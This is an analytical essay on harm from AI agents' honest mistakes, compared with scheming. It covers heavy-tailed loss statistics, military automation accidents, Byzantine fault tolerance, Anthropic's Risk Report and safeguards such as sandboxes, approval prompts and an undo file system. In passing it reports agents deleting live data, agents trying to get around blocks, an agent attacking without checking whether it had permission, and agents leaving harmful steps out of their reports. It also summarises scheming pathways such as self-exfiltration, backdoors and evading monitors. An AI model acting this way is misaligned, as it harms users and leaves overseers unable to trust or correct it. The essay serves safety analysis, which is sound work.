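A crash also leaves most of a machine's data intact. If faulty agents had spent those 78 minutes deleting files on 8.5 million machines, many owners would have had nothing to restore. The two accidents support part of the case that blunders stay small, because neither fault resisted correction and people recovered. But the faults' speed and reach were enough to cause enormous damage without a target or a plan.

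### Mistakes with weapons

Scharre makes the most detailed case that mistakes alone could kill many people. The case rests on damage potential, the amount of damage a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on what the system can do, how fast it acts, how far it can reach and how long it runs before somebody steps in, but not on how likely an error is.

Scharre compares weapons that attack enemy radars. Suppose they all use the same targeting software, and it mistakes civilian or friendly equipment for an enemy radar.

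- A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. It can hit one wrong target, and only if that target is close to the intended one.
- A Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It too can hit only one target, but it has far more opportunities to find a wrong one.
- A hypothetical autonomous drone could carry several missiles and stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours, attacking wrong targets until it runs out.

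All three weapons have the same software error, but it can do more harm in a weapon with more freedom to act on it. Likewise, an error can do more harm in an agent with wider access.

Scharre then considers a fleet of weapons, many of which could fail at once because every weapon of the same type probably has the same flaw. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same one. A mass failure could kill many civilians, attack a military's own forces, or unintentionally escalate a crisis.

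Keeping a person in charge of each attack would help, but it wouldn't fully prevent mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, the software misidentified a British jet as a missile, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot. An Army investigation later criticized the Patriot crews' culture of trusting the system without question.

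Commanders then kept the batteries on standby. Nine days after the first accident, a battery picked up a false missile track, and its operator switched it to "ready". The battery was in an automatic mode, so it fired and hit a US Navy jet. The precaution crews had learned from the first accident did not prevent a second with a different cause.

The Patriots made only 11 attacks in the campaign, so these two mistakes were 18% of the total. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while 60 batteries were deployed, so the system had millions of chances to make such a mistake.

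The Patriot accidents killed few people, but a false alarm on September 26, 1983 could have caused far greater harm. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming US nuclear missiles because its satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. He reported a malfunction, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

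This case shows a gap in the argument that only a competent optimizer could cause a catastrophe. The warning system had no plan and could not have defeated anyone. If it had led to a war, people would have supplied the planning, weapons and persistence. Maas describes a faster version, a "flash war", in which competing automated systems escalate a conflict before people can stop them.

These arguments depend on people connecting error-prone systems to lethal ones. Scharre's paper also predates language-model agents and concerns weapons that mostly did not exist when he wrote it. So it shows how a mistake could cause mass casualties, but not that anyone will create the conditions for that to happen.

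### Why rare accidents can dominate the total

One user reported that an agent wrecked a server at a cost of more than $10,000. The CrowdStrike outage cost $5 billion by the low estimate, as much as 500,000 accidents at $10,000 each. If accidents vary this much in size, counting them is a poor way to measure harm.

Losses are heavy-tailed when large ones become rarer only slowly as their size increases. In this made-up example, each hundredfold increase in size makes an accident 50 times rarer:

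| Loss per accident | Accidents per year | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 million |
| $1 million | 20 | $20 million |
| $100 million | 0.4 | $40 million |
| $10 billion | 0.008 | $80 million |

An accident costing $10 billion happens once in 125 years on average, but such accidents account for more than half of the expected annual loss of $150 million. About two years in three have no accident costing more than $1 million. Someone who looked only at one of those years would see more than 1,000 accidents and a total loss of around $30 million, a fifth of the expected annual loss.

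A longer record would be of limited help. Over ten years there would almost certainly be at least one $100 million accident, but only an 8% chance of a $10 billion one. And there won't be ten years of comparable data on AI agents, because the models and the access they are given change every few months.

A common formula for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss, the chance that an accident costs more than x is

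P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

The lower α is, the more of the expected loss comes from the largest accidents. The worst 1% of accidents cause about 5% of that loss if α is 3, and about 66% if α is 1.1. A collection of mostly small accidents may not contain enough large ones to tell these cases apart.

The argument shows only that the record so far, which consists mostly of small losses, can't rule out that rare disasters dominate the expected harm. It doesn't show that they do, because nobody appears to have estimated α for accidents with AI agents. The harm is also always limited by what an agent can reach. For example, an agent confined to one folder can't lose more than that folder. Larger losses become possible as people give agents wider access.

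Past success can also make people less careful. CrowdStrike lists four earlier releases of similar updates, all without trouble, among its reasons for trusting the faulty one. People may also learn too little from small failures. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a system used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Ten months later, one of them did, and Knight lost about 60 times as much.

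Kolt (2024) calls rare and very harmful AI events "algorithmic black swans" and argues that proposed regulations, such as the draft EU AI Act, focused on more immediate risks.

### Money, lives and control

Mistakes in ordinary software have already caused financial losses in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An AI agent with similar access could cause equally large losses without any new ability.

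Scharre and Maas describe in reasonable detail the steps by which mistakes could lead to mass casualties, mostly in cases involving weapons and military crises. An agent that runs a power grid or a hospital's systems could also cause deaths, but the number would depend heavily on backups and on how quickly staff could take over. The hospital disruptions after the CrowdStrike update are a warning, although the number of disruptions doesn't measure how many people died.

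Nobody appears to have set out a comparably detailed path from mistakes alone to permanent loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses loss of control and reliability in separate sections, and it distinguishes today's unintended behavior from the severe scenarios. Its reliability section warns that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene. It adds that agents sharing a model or tools may fail together, but that evidence of this in deployed systems is limited. It concludes that no combination of methods yet provides the reliability that critical uses require, but it doesn't estimate how large a failure could become.

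The report's reassurance about current systems is partly out of date. In February 2026 it said that agents couldn't operate on their own for long enough to cause loss of control, but by November METR was measuring agents on tasks that take people a work week. That progress gives a blundering agent more time to do damage between checks, though it doesn't give the agent a reason to evade its overseers.

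Mistakes could still contribute indirectly to a loss of control. An agent might accidentally disable a monitor while a different, scheming system was running, although the catastrophe would still require the scheming system. People could also gradually give up control by relying on AI for more and more decisions, including bad ones, and no longer correcting it, even if it would not resist correction. The report calls this passive loss of control and leaves it out of its main analysis.

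## Does planning for an ideal optimizer also cover blunders?

A company that has prepared for everything a skilled, hostile agent could do has also prepared for a confused agent with the same access, because the confused agent can't do anything the hostile one couldn't do on purpose. But most plans cover only what a hostile agent would have reason to do, which leaves out many blunders.

### The argument for yes

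A policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from everything it has seen so far. Let Π be the set of all policies that the agent's affordances allow, and let H(π) be the harm that results if the agent follows policy π. Suppose a safeguard guarantees that

H(π) ≤ B for every π in Π

A blundering agent still follows one of the policies in Π, so it can't cause more harm than B. If it acts partly at random, it is in effect choosing one of those policies at random, and the limit still holds. This is true regardless of what the agent wants, believes or is good at.

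Suppose an agent can change the files in one folder and can't affect anything else, and replacing those files would cost $5,000. A saboteur with this access can do $5,000 of damage, and so can an agent that mistakes the folder for trash.

Another way to find the limit is to imagine an ideal saboteur, an optimizer whose only goal is to maximize H. If the saboteur can't exceed B, no other agent can. So planning for an ideal optimizer also covers blunders, provided the optimizer's goal is the harm itself.

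The guarantee also depends on knowing what is in Π. PocketOS had an unsecured token that could delete its production data, and Anthropic's security exercises had an internet connection that nobody intended. In both cases the agent could do more than people thought. This mistake would also have undermined a plan against a hostile agent, so it isn't a weakness specific to the argument about blunders.

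### Why researchers plan for the worst case

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long urged people who work on AI alignment to adopt a "security mindset", the habit of asking how an intelligent attacker would break a system instead of whether it works in normal use. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, agrees with much of this but distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. People often conflate these reasons, but they have different implications for blunders.

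Shlegeris concludes that people facing an AI that is optimizing against them need systems that they can strongly argue are infallible. If ten smart people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, the AI will probably find a trick that they miss. It doesn't help that only a small share of possible actions would be disastrous, because the AI is searching for those actions.

The risk from blunders depends on how rare disastrous actions are, because a blundering agent isn't searching for them. Shlegeris makes a similar point about training. Because training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, the risk of getting one depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce.

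Shlegeris also defends "Murphyjitsu", the practice of guarding against a long list of unlikely failures. A terrorist joining the team that labels training data is an improbable cause of disaster, but there may be 100 other scenarios about as plausible. This reasoning applies well to blunders, because there are a great many that few people would predict, such as an agent deleting a home directory because of a file named "~".

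The reason closest to the containment argument comes from cryptography, where researchers ask how two people can communicate privately if an eavesdropper reads every message. Usually nobody is reading them, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. Solutions to the pessimistic problem generally carry over to easier ones, but not the other way around. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than realistic cases.

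Whether a solution carries over depends on what counts as an easier problem. An eavesdropper who reads everything is the worst case for privacy, but not for data loss. Suppose a company encrypts its records so well that no eavesdropper can read them, and an employee then deletes the key by mistake. The strong encryption makes this accident worse, because the company can't read the records either.

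### A guarantee that covers both

Computer science has a good example of a safeguard that works against both malice and accident. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) addresses how a reliable computer system can keep working when a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of it. The paper describes this problem as a story about an army.

Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends the others, his lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but traitors "may do anything they wish".

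Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who is told to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending them different orders.

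The problem has a solution with four generals. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have two correct versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

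Lamport and colleagues prove that in general it takes at least 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors. If 3f generals could do it, three generals could each play the parts of f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The result assumes that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. If generals can sign messages with signatures nobody can forge, the problem is solvable with any number of traitors.

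The proof does not depend on the traitor's motives. A machine that sends garbage because of a loose wire is doing something a traitor could do, so the guarantee covers it. This is the containment argument with Π containing everything a faulty machine could send.

Such broad coverage requires many messages. The four-general procedure uses nine per order, three from the commander and six between the lieutenants. Tolerating two traitors takes seven generals and, with the paper's procedure, 156 messages per order.

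The guarantee is also only that the loyal generals will agree on an order, which can still be a bad one. If a loyal commander misjudges the enemy and orders an attack, every loyal general attacks. Similarly, if a company keeps synchronized copies of a database on four machines and an agent with valid credentials deletes a table by mistake, all four machines will correctly carry out the deletion, because the guarantee only protects against faulty machines.

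The proof also applies only if at most f machines are faulty, and that condition may not hold. Suppose each of four machines is faulty 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, two or more are faulty at once about one time in 1,700. With seven machines, three or more are faulty at once about one time in 29,000. But if the machines share a flaw that makes them all fail together 1% of the time, the system fails one time in 100 however many machines there are. Copies of one AI model are likely to break the condition in this way, and the 1986 experiment with separately written programs suggests that independent development doesn't fully prevent shared failures.

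### A thief needs the server running

Most accounts of dangerous AI list goals that an AI might plausibly have, then describe how it would competently pursue them. This approach covers far fewer policies than Π does.

Suppose a company gives an agent administrator access to a server that holds its customer database on one disk and the backups on another. The security team imagines an AI that secretly tries to copy the customers' data and keep using the server's processors for its own purposes. Such an AI would need the server to stay up and the staff to notice nothing unusual. It would not wipe the disks, because that would end its access and start an investigation.

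The team therefore expects a leak at worst and estimates the cost at $3 million. It caps outgoing data so that at most 1% of the database can leave before somebody notices. If the cost is proportional to the data lost, the worst case falls to $30,000. This reasoning is valid for a thief with those aims.

Then the disk fills up, and an employee asks the agent to free some space. The agent mistakes the backups for leftover files and deletes them. It then tries to clear a temporary folder, gets the path wrong and wipes the live database. The company loses $20 million. The cap doesn't prevent any of this because no data leaves the server.

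| Agent | Does its plan need the server? | Worst outcome | Does the data cap help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert thief | Yes | Customers' data leaks | Yes |
| Saboteur | No | Data and backups wiped | No |
| Blunderer | It has no such plan | Data and backups wiped | No |

If the team had imagined a saboteur, it would have seen that one agent could destroy both the data and the backups, and it might have moved the backups out of the agent's reach. That would also have protected the company from the blunderer. But sabotage doesn't appear on many lists of plausible AI goals, because pointless destruction at an early stage helps achieve few goals.

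An AI that had copied what it wanted from a server might wipe the server to cover its tracks before leaving. Whether the theft model covers wiping therefore depends on details of the imagined plan, which are unrelated to how likely a blunder is.

The $30,000 estimate is wrong as a limit on what the agent can cost the company, even if the team set the right priorities. A defender of the narrower model could argue that the team was right to work on theft by a capable AI first because it is the greater danger in the long run, and that may be true.

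### If every behavior is optimal for some goal

One reply to the server example is that for any sequence of actions, we can invent a goal that the sequence serves perfectly. For instance, the goal could give the agent a score of 1 if it does exactly what it did and 0 otherwise. An agent that wipes its own server is then an ideal optimizer for the goal of wiping its server in exactly that way. If every policy is optimal for some goal, a plan that covers optimizers with any goal must also cover agents that blunder.

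The reply is right, but it gives up the predictions that made the narrower model useful. The security team could rule out wiping only because it had assumed that the AI wanted to keep the server. If the AI could have any goal, the team can no longer predict that it will hide its actions, gather resources or preserve anything, so the team must again limit harm for every policy in Π. People go wrong when they use the narrow list of goals to conclude that an outcome won't happen, then switch to the unlimited list when somebody asks about accidents.

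A more useful extension keeps the plausible goals but allows the agent to have false beliefs. An agent that wants to free disk space and is certain the backups are leftovers is acting sensibly when it deletes them. The team could list likely misunderstandings ("the agent thinks this is the test server") and ask what a competent agent would do under each. This would predict many of the accidents in earlier sections, including Lemos's emptied database.

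It would still miss some, because an ideal optimizer also knows how much certainty an action requires. Suppose deleting leftovers is worth 1 unit to the user, and deleting the real backups costs 1,000. If the agent thinks the files are leftovers with probability p, deletion is worthwhile on average only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 1,000

which requires p to be above 99.9%. An agent that is 99% sure should leave the files alone or, better still, look inside one. A model of ideal agents with false beliefs therefore predicts deletion only when the agent is almost certain. Real agents often act on much less. In Anthropic's security exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 hardly ever raised the question of whether it had permission to attack a real company, although it could work out the answer when asked. Slips in execution, such as a mistyped path, need no false belief about the world at all.

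### Reassurance that doesn't transfer

Some people argue that current AI systems are safe because they lack the skill to carry out a long deception. This argument doesn't cover a mistaken deletion, which takes one command. Unreliability can make deception less likely to succeed but harmful mistakes more likely. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors, a secret plan with 50 necessary steps has about an 8% chance of success. Over 50 steps of ordinary work, the same agent has a 92% chance of making at least one error. Most errors are harmless, but a less reliable agent makes more errors and is therefore more likely to make a harmful one.

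Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, claims, for example, that the model couldn't undermine Anthropic's tests of its alignment, partly because of its "limited reliability on complex tasks". That is a fair point about sabotage, but the same unreliability makes blunders more likely.

Other arguments rely on signs of intent. A schemer has to work out a plan, and it may leave traces in its written reasoning or probe its surroundings first. An agent about to delete the wrong folder by mistake has no harmful plan to reveal. It believes it has the right folder, so its reasoning looks much like that of an agent that does.

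Limiting the damage from each run doesn't necessarily keep the total small. Suppose a safeguard keeps the damage from any run below $1,000. A million runs could still cost nearly $1 billion, or about $1 million if only one run in 1,000 comes close to the limit and the rest do no damage. The safeguard is valuable because it prevents a large single accident, but the company also needs to know how often small ones happen.

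Repeated attempts at scheming can work in the defenders' favor. If reviewers have an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, a schemer that has to try 44 times has only about a 1% chance of escaping notice. One discovery may be enough to stop the scheming, because the model's copies probably share the same goal and the developer can withdraw the model. Discovering one blunder is similarly useful only if it exposes a consistent error that the developer can correct. Catching a chance slip doesn't stop the other copies from making more.

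### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good test of how much these distinctions matter in a real safety argument, because Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. The threat it considers is that an AI with powerful access inside an organization uses that access to exploit or tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later.

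The table simplifies each claim. "Pervasive" misalignment occurs across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones. The last two columns are an assessment of how each claim bears on blunders.

| Claim | What it mainly rests on | Does it limit blunders? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Limited ability to evade oversight | No, a mistaken deletion needs no concealment |
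| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | Bad behavior so far mostly served the user's task | Partly, if it includes reckless overreach |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Tests and experience with earlier models | No, a well-meaning model can still err |
| 4. Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Similar evidence, with less confidence | No, for the same reason |
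| 5. Safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Catching harmful acts and responding | Partly, where the response ignores motive |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same, with less confidence | Partly, for the same reason |
| 7. The threat modeling is sufficient | Eight pathways to harm cover what matters | No, it concerns misalignment |
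| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses low risk | Planting it is hard, and few people would want to | No |

The whole case relies heavily on Claim 1. thezvi notes in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic itself expects many of the other claims to fail if models do have strong covert capabilities. So evidence that is central to the case has no bearing on whether a model might cause harm by mistake with a single command.

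Claims 3 and 4 are about whether the model has a hidden tendency to do objectionable things. As thezvi explains, the definitions allow for "incoherent" misalignment, in which a model does such things without pursuing any consistent aim. Anthropic is therefore not assuming an ideal optimizer, and the simplest form of this section's criticism would be unfair to it.

A computation inside the model counts as misaligned only if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave). According to thezvi, these conditions leave out honest mistakes and failures of ability, and the threat model explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code.

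In February, the threat model in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, excluded "honest mistakes". Anthropic's ratings over the year therefore don't all cover the same kinds of event.

The Risk Report's "low" rating for misalignment does not cover everything an agent might break. The report's two other main subjects are automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, and neither covers accidents in general. Anthropic is entitled to cover other risks elsewhere, and the misalignment section has a heading for considerations outside its scope. According to thezvi, Anthropic is clear there that it assesses present models, not future ones, though it does consider how current misalignment could affect later models.

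#### Deciding what counts as a mistake

The boundary is hard to apply to real events. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In July, Anthropic had described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures. By that description, they look much like honest mistakes, which the threat model excludes.

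By August 31, Anthropic's explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Under this explanation, the incidents belong in the Risk Report. The harm to the companies involved was the same under either explanation. If the scope of a safety case depends on motive, nobody can tell whether it covered an incident until they know why the model acted as it did. Working that out took Anthropic weeks and many replays.

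#### Accidental versions of the eight pathways

The Risk Report's eight pathways are all deliberate acts by an AI model: doing poor safety research on purpose, sabotaging particular safety projects, planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, copying itself out of the company, running a hidden copy of itself inside the company, undermining other AI developers, and undermining governments' decisions.

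Several of these could also happen by accident, with similar effects. An agent could introduce a bug into a safety test that makes a dangerous model look safe, leave a security hole in the code, or mix the wrong files into a training set. Accidents would be less targeted, and some bugs would make a safe model look dangerous. But researchers are more likely to investigate an alarming result than a reassuring one, so the bugs that remain may tend to be the ones that hide danger.

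The restriction to deliberate acts leaves out much less harm when the pathway is an agent copying itself out or running a hidden copy than it does on other pathways. An agent might upload a model's files to a public site by mistake, but it wouldn't then set up somewhere to run and defend itself. This fits with the earlier conclusion that nobody has described a convincing route from mistakes alone to permanent loss of control.

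thezvi thinks that a failure at OpenAI has already shown the danger of focusing on intent. In the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, most of the harm was a side effect, including accidental corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline. An agent that corrupts the pipeline by accident can damage safety research as badly as one that sets out to falsify its results. The commentary also passes on a point from the AI researcher Nate Soares, that an AI can be careless in starting sub-agents or training a new model, and a mistake of this kind can produce a system that is misaligned.

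An unconsidered kind of accident would matter most for Claim 7, that the threat modeling is sufficient. thezvi objects that if people designed the safeguards with a list of eight dangers in front of them, covering those eight is little evidence that the safeguards cover unlisted ones. Similarly, a teacher who has drilled a class on eight exam questions can't judge its knowledge of the subject from those eight answers. The objection also applies to unforeseen scheming, but accidents can surprise people in more ways because they don't have to make sense as a plan.

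METR's outside review of Anthropic's risk report covers the misalignment section, so it isn't an independent assessment of the harm from honest mistakes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

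Some of the safeguards in the Risk Report would also help against blunders. Anthropic lists sandboxes, for instance, and a sandbox blocks the same actions whatever the agent's reason for trying them. The company may well be better protected against blunders than its written argument shows, but someone would have to argue that separately, starting from what the agents can access.

### Strict limits and visible mistakes

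Defenders of optimizer-based planning can reply that strict limits on an untrusted agent's access stop both blunders and scheming. This is the containment argument again, and it is conclusive for an agent with very little access.

Agents with very little access aren't much use, though. An agent that migrates a database has to be able to change it. Once some dangerous access is unavoidable, people have to decide which harms to block, and they base that decision on a threat model. The cap on outgoing data was strict but limited the wrong thing. Jha and colleagues likewise consider it unclear how much existing defenses built for adversaries help against accidental meltdowns.

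Customers may also give a model more access because its developer has shown that it has no hidden goals. The added access exposes them to more harm from blunders, since evidence about the model's motives doesn't show that it makes few mistakes.

The other reply is that blunders, unlike schemes, are usually visible, so people notice and fix them. This reply has considerable merit. Railway, Amazon and OpenAI all announced changes after accidents, and Anthropic described changes to its own practices about a month after disclosing its first three incidents. If an AI had schemed and hidden its work, the companies might not have known there was anything to fix.

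But a mistake can go unnoticed even when no one hides it, as Anthropic's fourth incident did. It happened in January 2026, but the search behind the July disclosure missed it. Anthropic came across the relevant set of transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR. There were too many records to read. Even after a first automated scan, Anthropic's later search left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. As thezvi points out, Anthropic found the other three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old tests.

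Agents also leave many harmful steps out of their final reports, and people can fix only the causes they find.

Fixing mistakes as they appear works best for frequent ones. If people run an agent a million times a day, a mistake that happens once in ten million runs turns up about every ten days, and the developer gets many chances to correct it. One that happens once in ten billion runs turns up about every 27 years. Unless near misses reveal it sooner, the developer will first learn of it from the damage, and by then the model in use will probably be several generations newer than the one people tested.

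## What reduces the harm from blunders?

Some protections work whatever the mistake. If an agent can't write to a folder, it can't damage the folder's contents, whether it is misled by a name, mistypes a path or makes a mistake nobody has thought of. Other protections work only on certain mistakes, such as random ones or ones the agent has reason to suspect.

### Narrow access

Codex's default sandbox lets an agent write only inside the current project's folder. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, none of the reported GPT-5.6 Sol deletions happened with either that sandbox or approvals switched on. Vaughan relies on public reports, but the claim fits OpenAI's description of the typical case. Inside the sandbox, a command to delete the home directory would have failed, even if the agent was wrong about $HOME.

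Vaughan recommends setting an agent's access by how much loss you could tolerate, rather than by what you expect the model to do. This is practical because it doesn't require knowing the agent's error rate, which can take billions of harmless steps to establish.

The same logic applies to keeping test systems apart from live ones, but labeling them isn't enough. If Bruno Lemos's test setup had used a password that the live database rejected, the mislabeled address would have produced an error and the tables would have survived. Likewise, if PocketOS's token had worked only for web domains, it could not have been used to delete a volume.

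Restricting an agent's access takes time and gets in the way of real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox was poorly suited to the job. For example, it blocked tests and software builds while leaving everything inside the sandbox open to damage. Users who keep hitting such blocks tend to turn the protection off. One such user disabled Cursor's delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

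An agent that is blocked may try to get around the block, as agents did in the Cornell tests. Limits on access therefore work best when there are no stray passwords or tokens for the agent to find.

### Asking a person first

When an agent's job requires dangerous access, the usual safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve each command, but people soon stop reading these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading the prompts, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

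Anthropic ran a more telling test, and the software site Hyrax reported the results. People blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with this classifier, so it had an interest in the result. A classifier that blocked everything would also score 100%, so false alarms matter as much as catches. Still, even fresh reviewers missed about five in six dangerous commands, which is hard to explain by fatigue alone.

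Approval prompts fall short partly because they show the command but not what it will do. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" is approving whatever that script contains. Zhong and colleagues counted 31 reports in which the prompt gave too little information for a real decision, and 80 in which the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may be objecting to the approach rather than spotting a danger, but they evidently read plans more closely than commands. It seems sensible for agents to ask for confirmation only before the few steps that nobody can undo, and to describe the effect in plain words: "This deletes the live bookings database. The last outside backup is three months old."

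Automatic reviewers can also miss blunders. Daniel Vaughan describes a case from April 2026 in which an agent was rewriting a project in another programming language. The agent decided the rewrite was complete enough and moved to delete the project, and Codex's automatic reviewer approved the deletion. The reviewer could assess the command, but it was no better able than the agent to judge whether the rewrite was finished.

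### Agents that stop when unsure

Pauses would be less of a nuisance if agents paused only when they lacked information they needed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that training, benchmarks and product metrics all push agents to proceed even when information is missing, a tendency they call compliance bias. A benchmark that scores only finished tasks can give full marks to an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly, and none to one that stops to ask.

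They want agents to pause in three situations:

- A required detail is missing. A user says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", and the company employs two Sarahs.
- The agent can't confirm the state of things. It has restarted a server but hasn't checked that the server came back.
- The next step is a serious commitment that nobody has approved, such as paying a $5,000 bonus.

A program outside the model enforces the pause, so the pause doesn't depend on the model keeping track of it through a long session. Before a tool runs, the program checks that every required field is present, checks the system's state up to five times, and has a second model search the conversation for explicit approval. If something is missing, the program blocks the call and reports what the agent needs.

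Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tried this on 144 simulated requests about staff records and servers. In 120 of them something was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied everything. They compared it with a bare agent and with an agent that had only written instructions to be careful. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Model | Risky requests blocked: bare / instructions / outside check | Safe requests carried out: bare / instructions / outside check |
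|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 63% / 88% | 92% / 83% / 75% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o almost useless because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. For all seven models, the outside check blocked 87.5% to 91% of risky requests, and the agents still carried out 75% to 92% of safe ones.

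The comparison is biased toward the outside check, though, because the model's prompt in that condition included an extra sentence telling it to go ahead if the user had already said yes. Adding that sentence to the instructions-only prompt might have recovered much of the lost usefulness without any outside program. The bare agents were told not to delay. There were also only 24 safe requests, so each one accounts for about four percentage points.

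For blunders, the bigger limitation is that these checks detect missing information, so they can miss a confident mistake. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy can still fill in every field. The approval check might save the data, but only if the request names the database and the user notices that it's the wrong one.

Agents also need a working way to stop, as the broken quit command in Anthropic's security exercise showed. Stopping more often means interrupting users more often. At 75%, a user has to repeat or clarify one in four legitimate requests.

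### Backups the agent can't reach

A backup turns a permanent loss into a delay, provided the same mistake can't destroy both copies. PocketOS's backups didn't meet this condition, and neither does the version history that many programmers rely on. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Git also skips any files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive.

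A backup is safer if accessing it requires a password that the agent never has. A forced delay on deletion, like the one Railway added, gives similar protection until the delay ends.

Restoring a backup loses whatever changed since the last copy. With hourly copies, that is half an hour of work on average. Backups also preserve damage that nobody has noticed. If an agent fills a file with invented figures and nobody notices for two weeks, a company that keeps seven daily copies will find the invented figures in all of them. Keeping some much older versions solves this but takes more storage. Backups also can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

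### A file system with an undo button

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes undo routine. It sits between the agent and the real disk and works like this:

1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it from the agent's view.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
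3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, in case going back was itself the mistake.
4. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS halts a program that tries to open a protected file and asks the user about that file. The answer can become a rule for later.
5. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and decides whether to apply them to the real disk. The agent can't apply them itself or edit the rules.

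To test YoloFS, the researchers gave Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) 11 ordinary tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage. For instance, a code formatter deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8, without extra instructions to look for trouble. In one of these, a style checker had deleted two files. The agent couldn't read the checker's code, but it found the deletions odd for such a tool and reversed them.

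In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source code to a new location and then deleted the original folder, and the agent took this for normal behavior. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the change.

The protection had little downside. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. File operations ran at almost normal speed.

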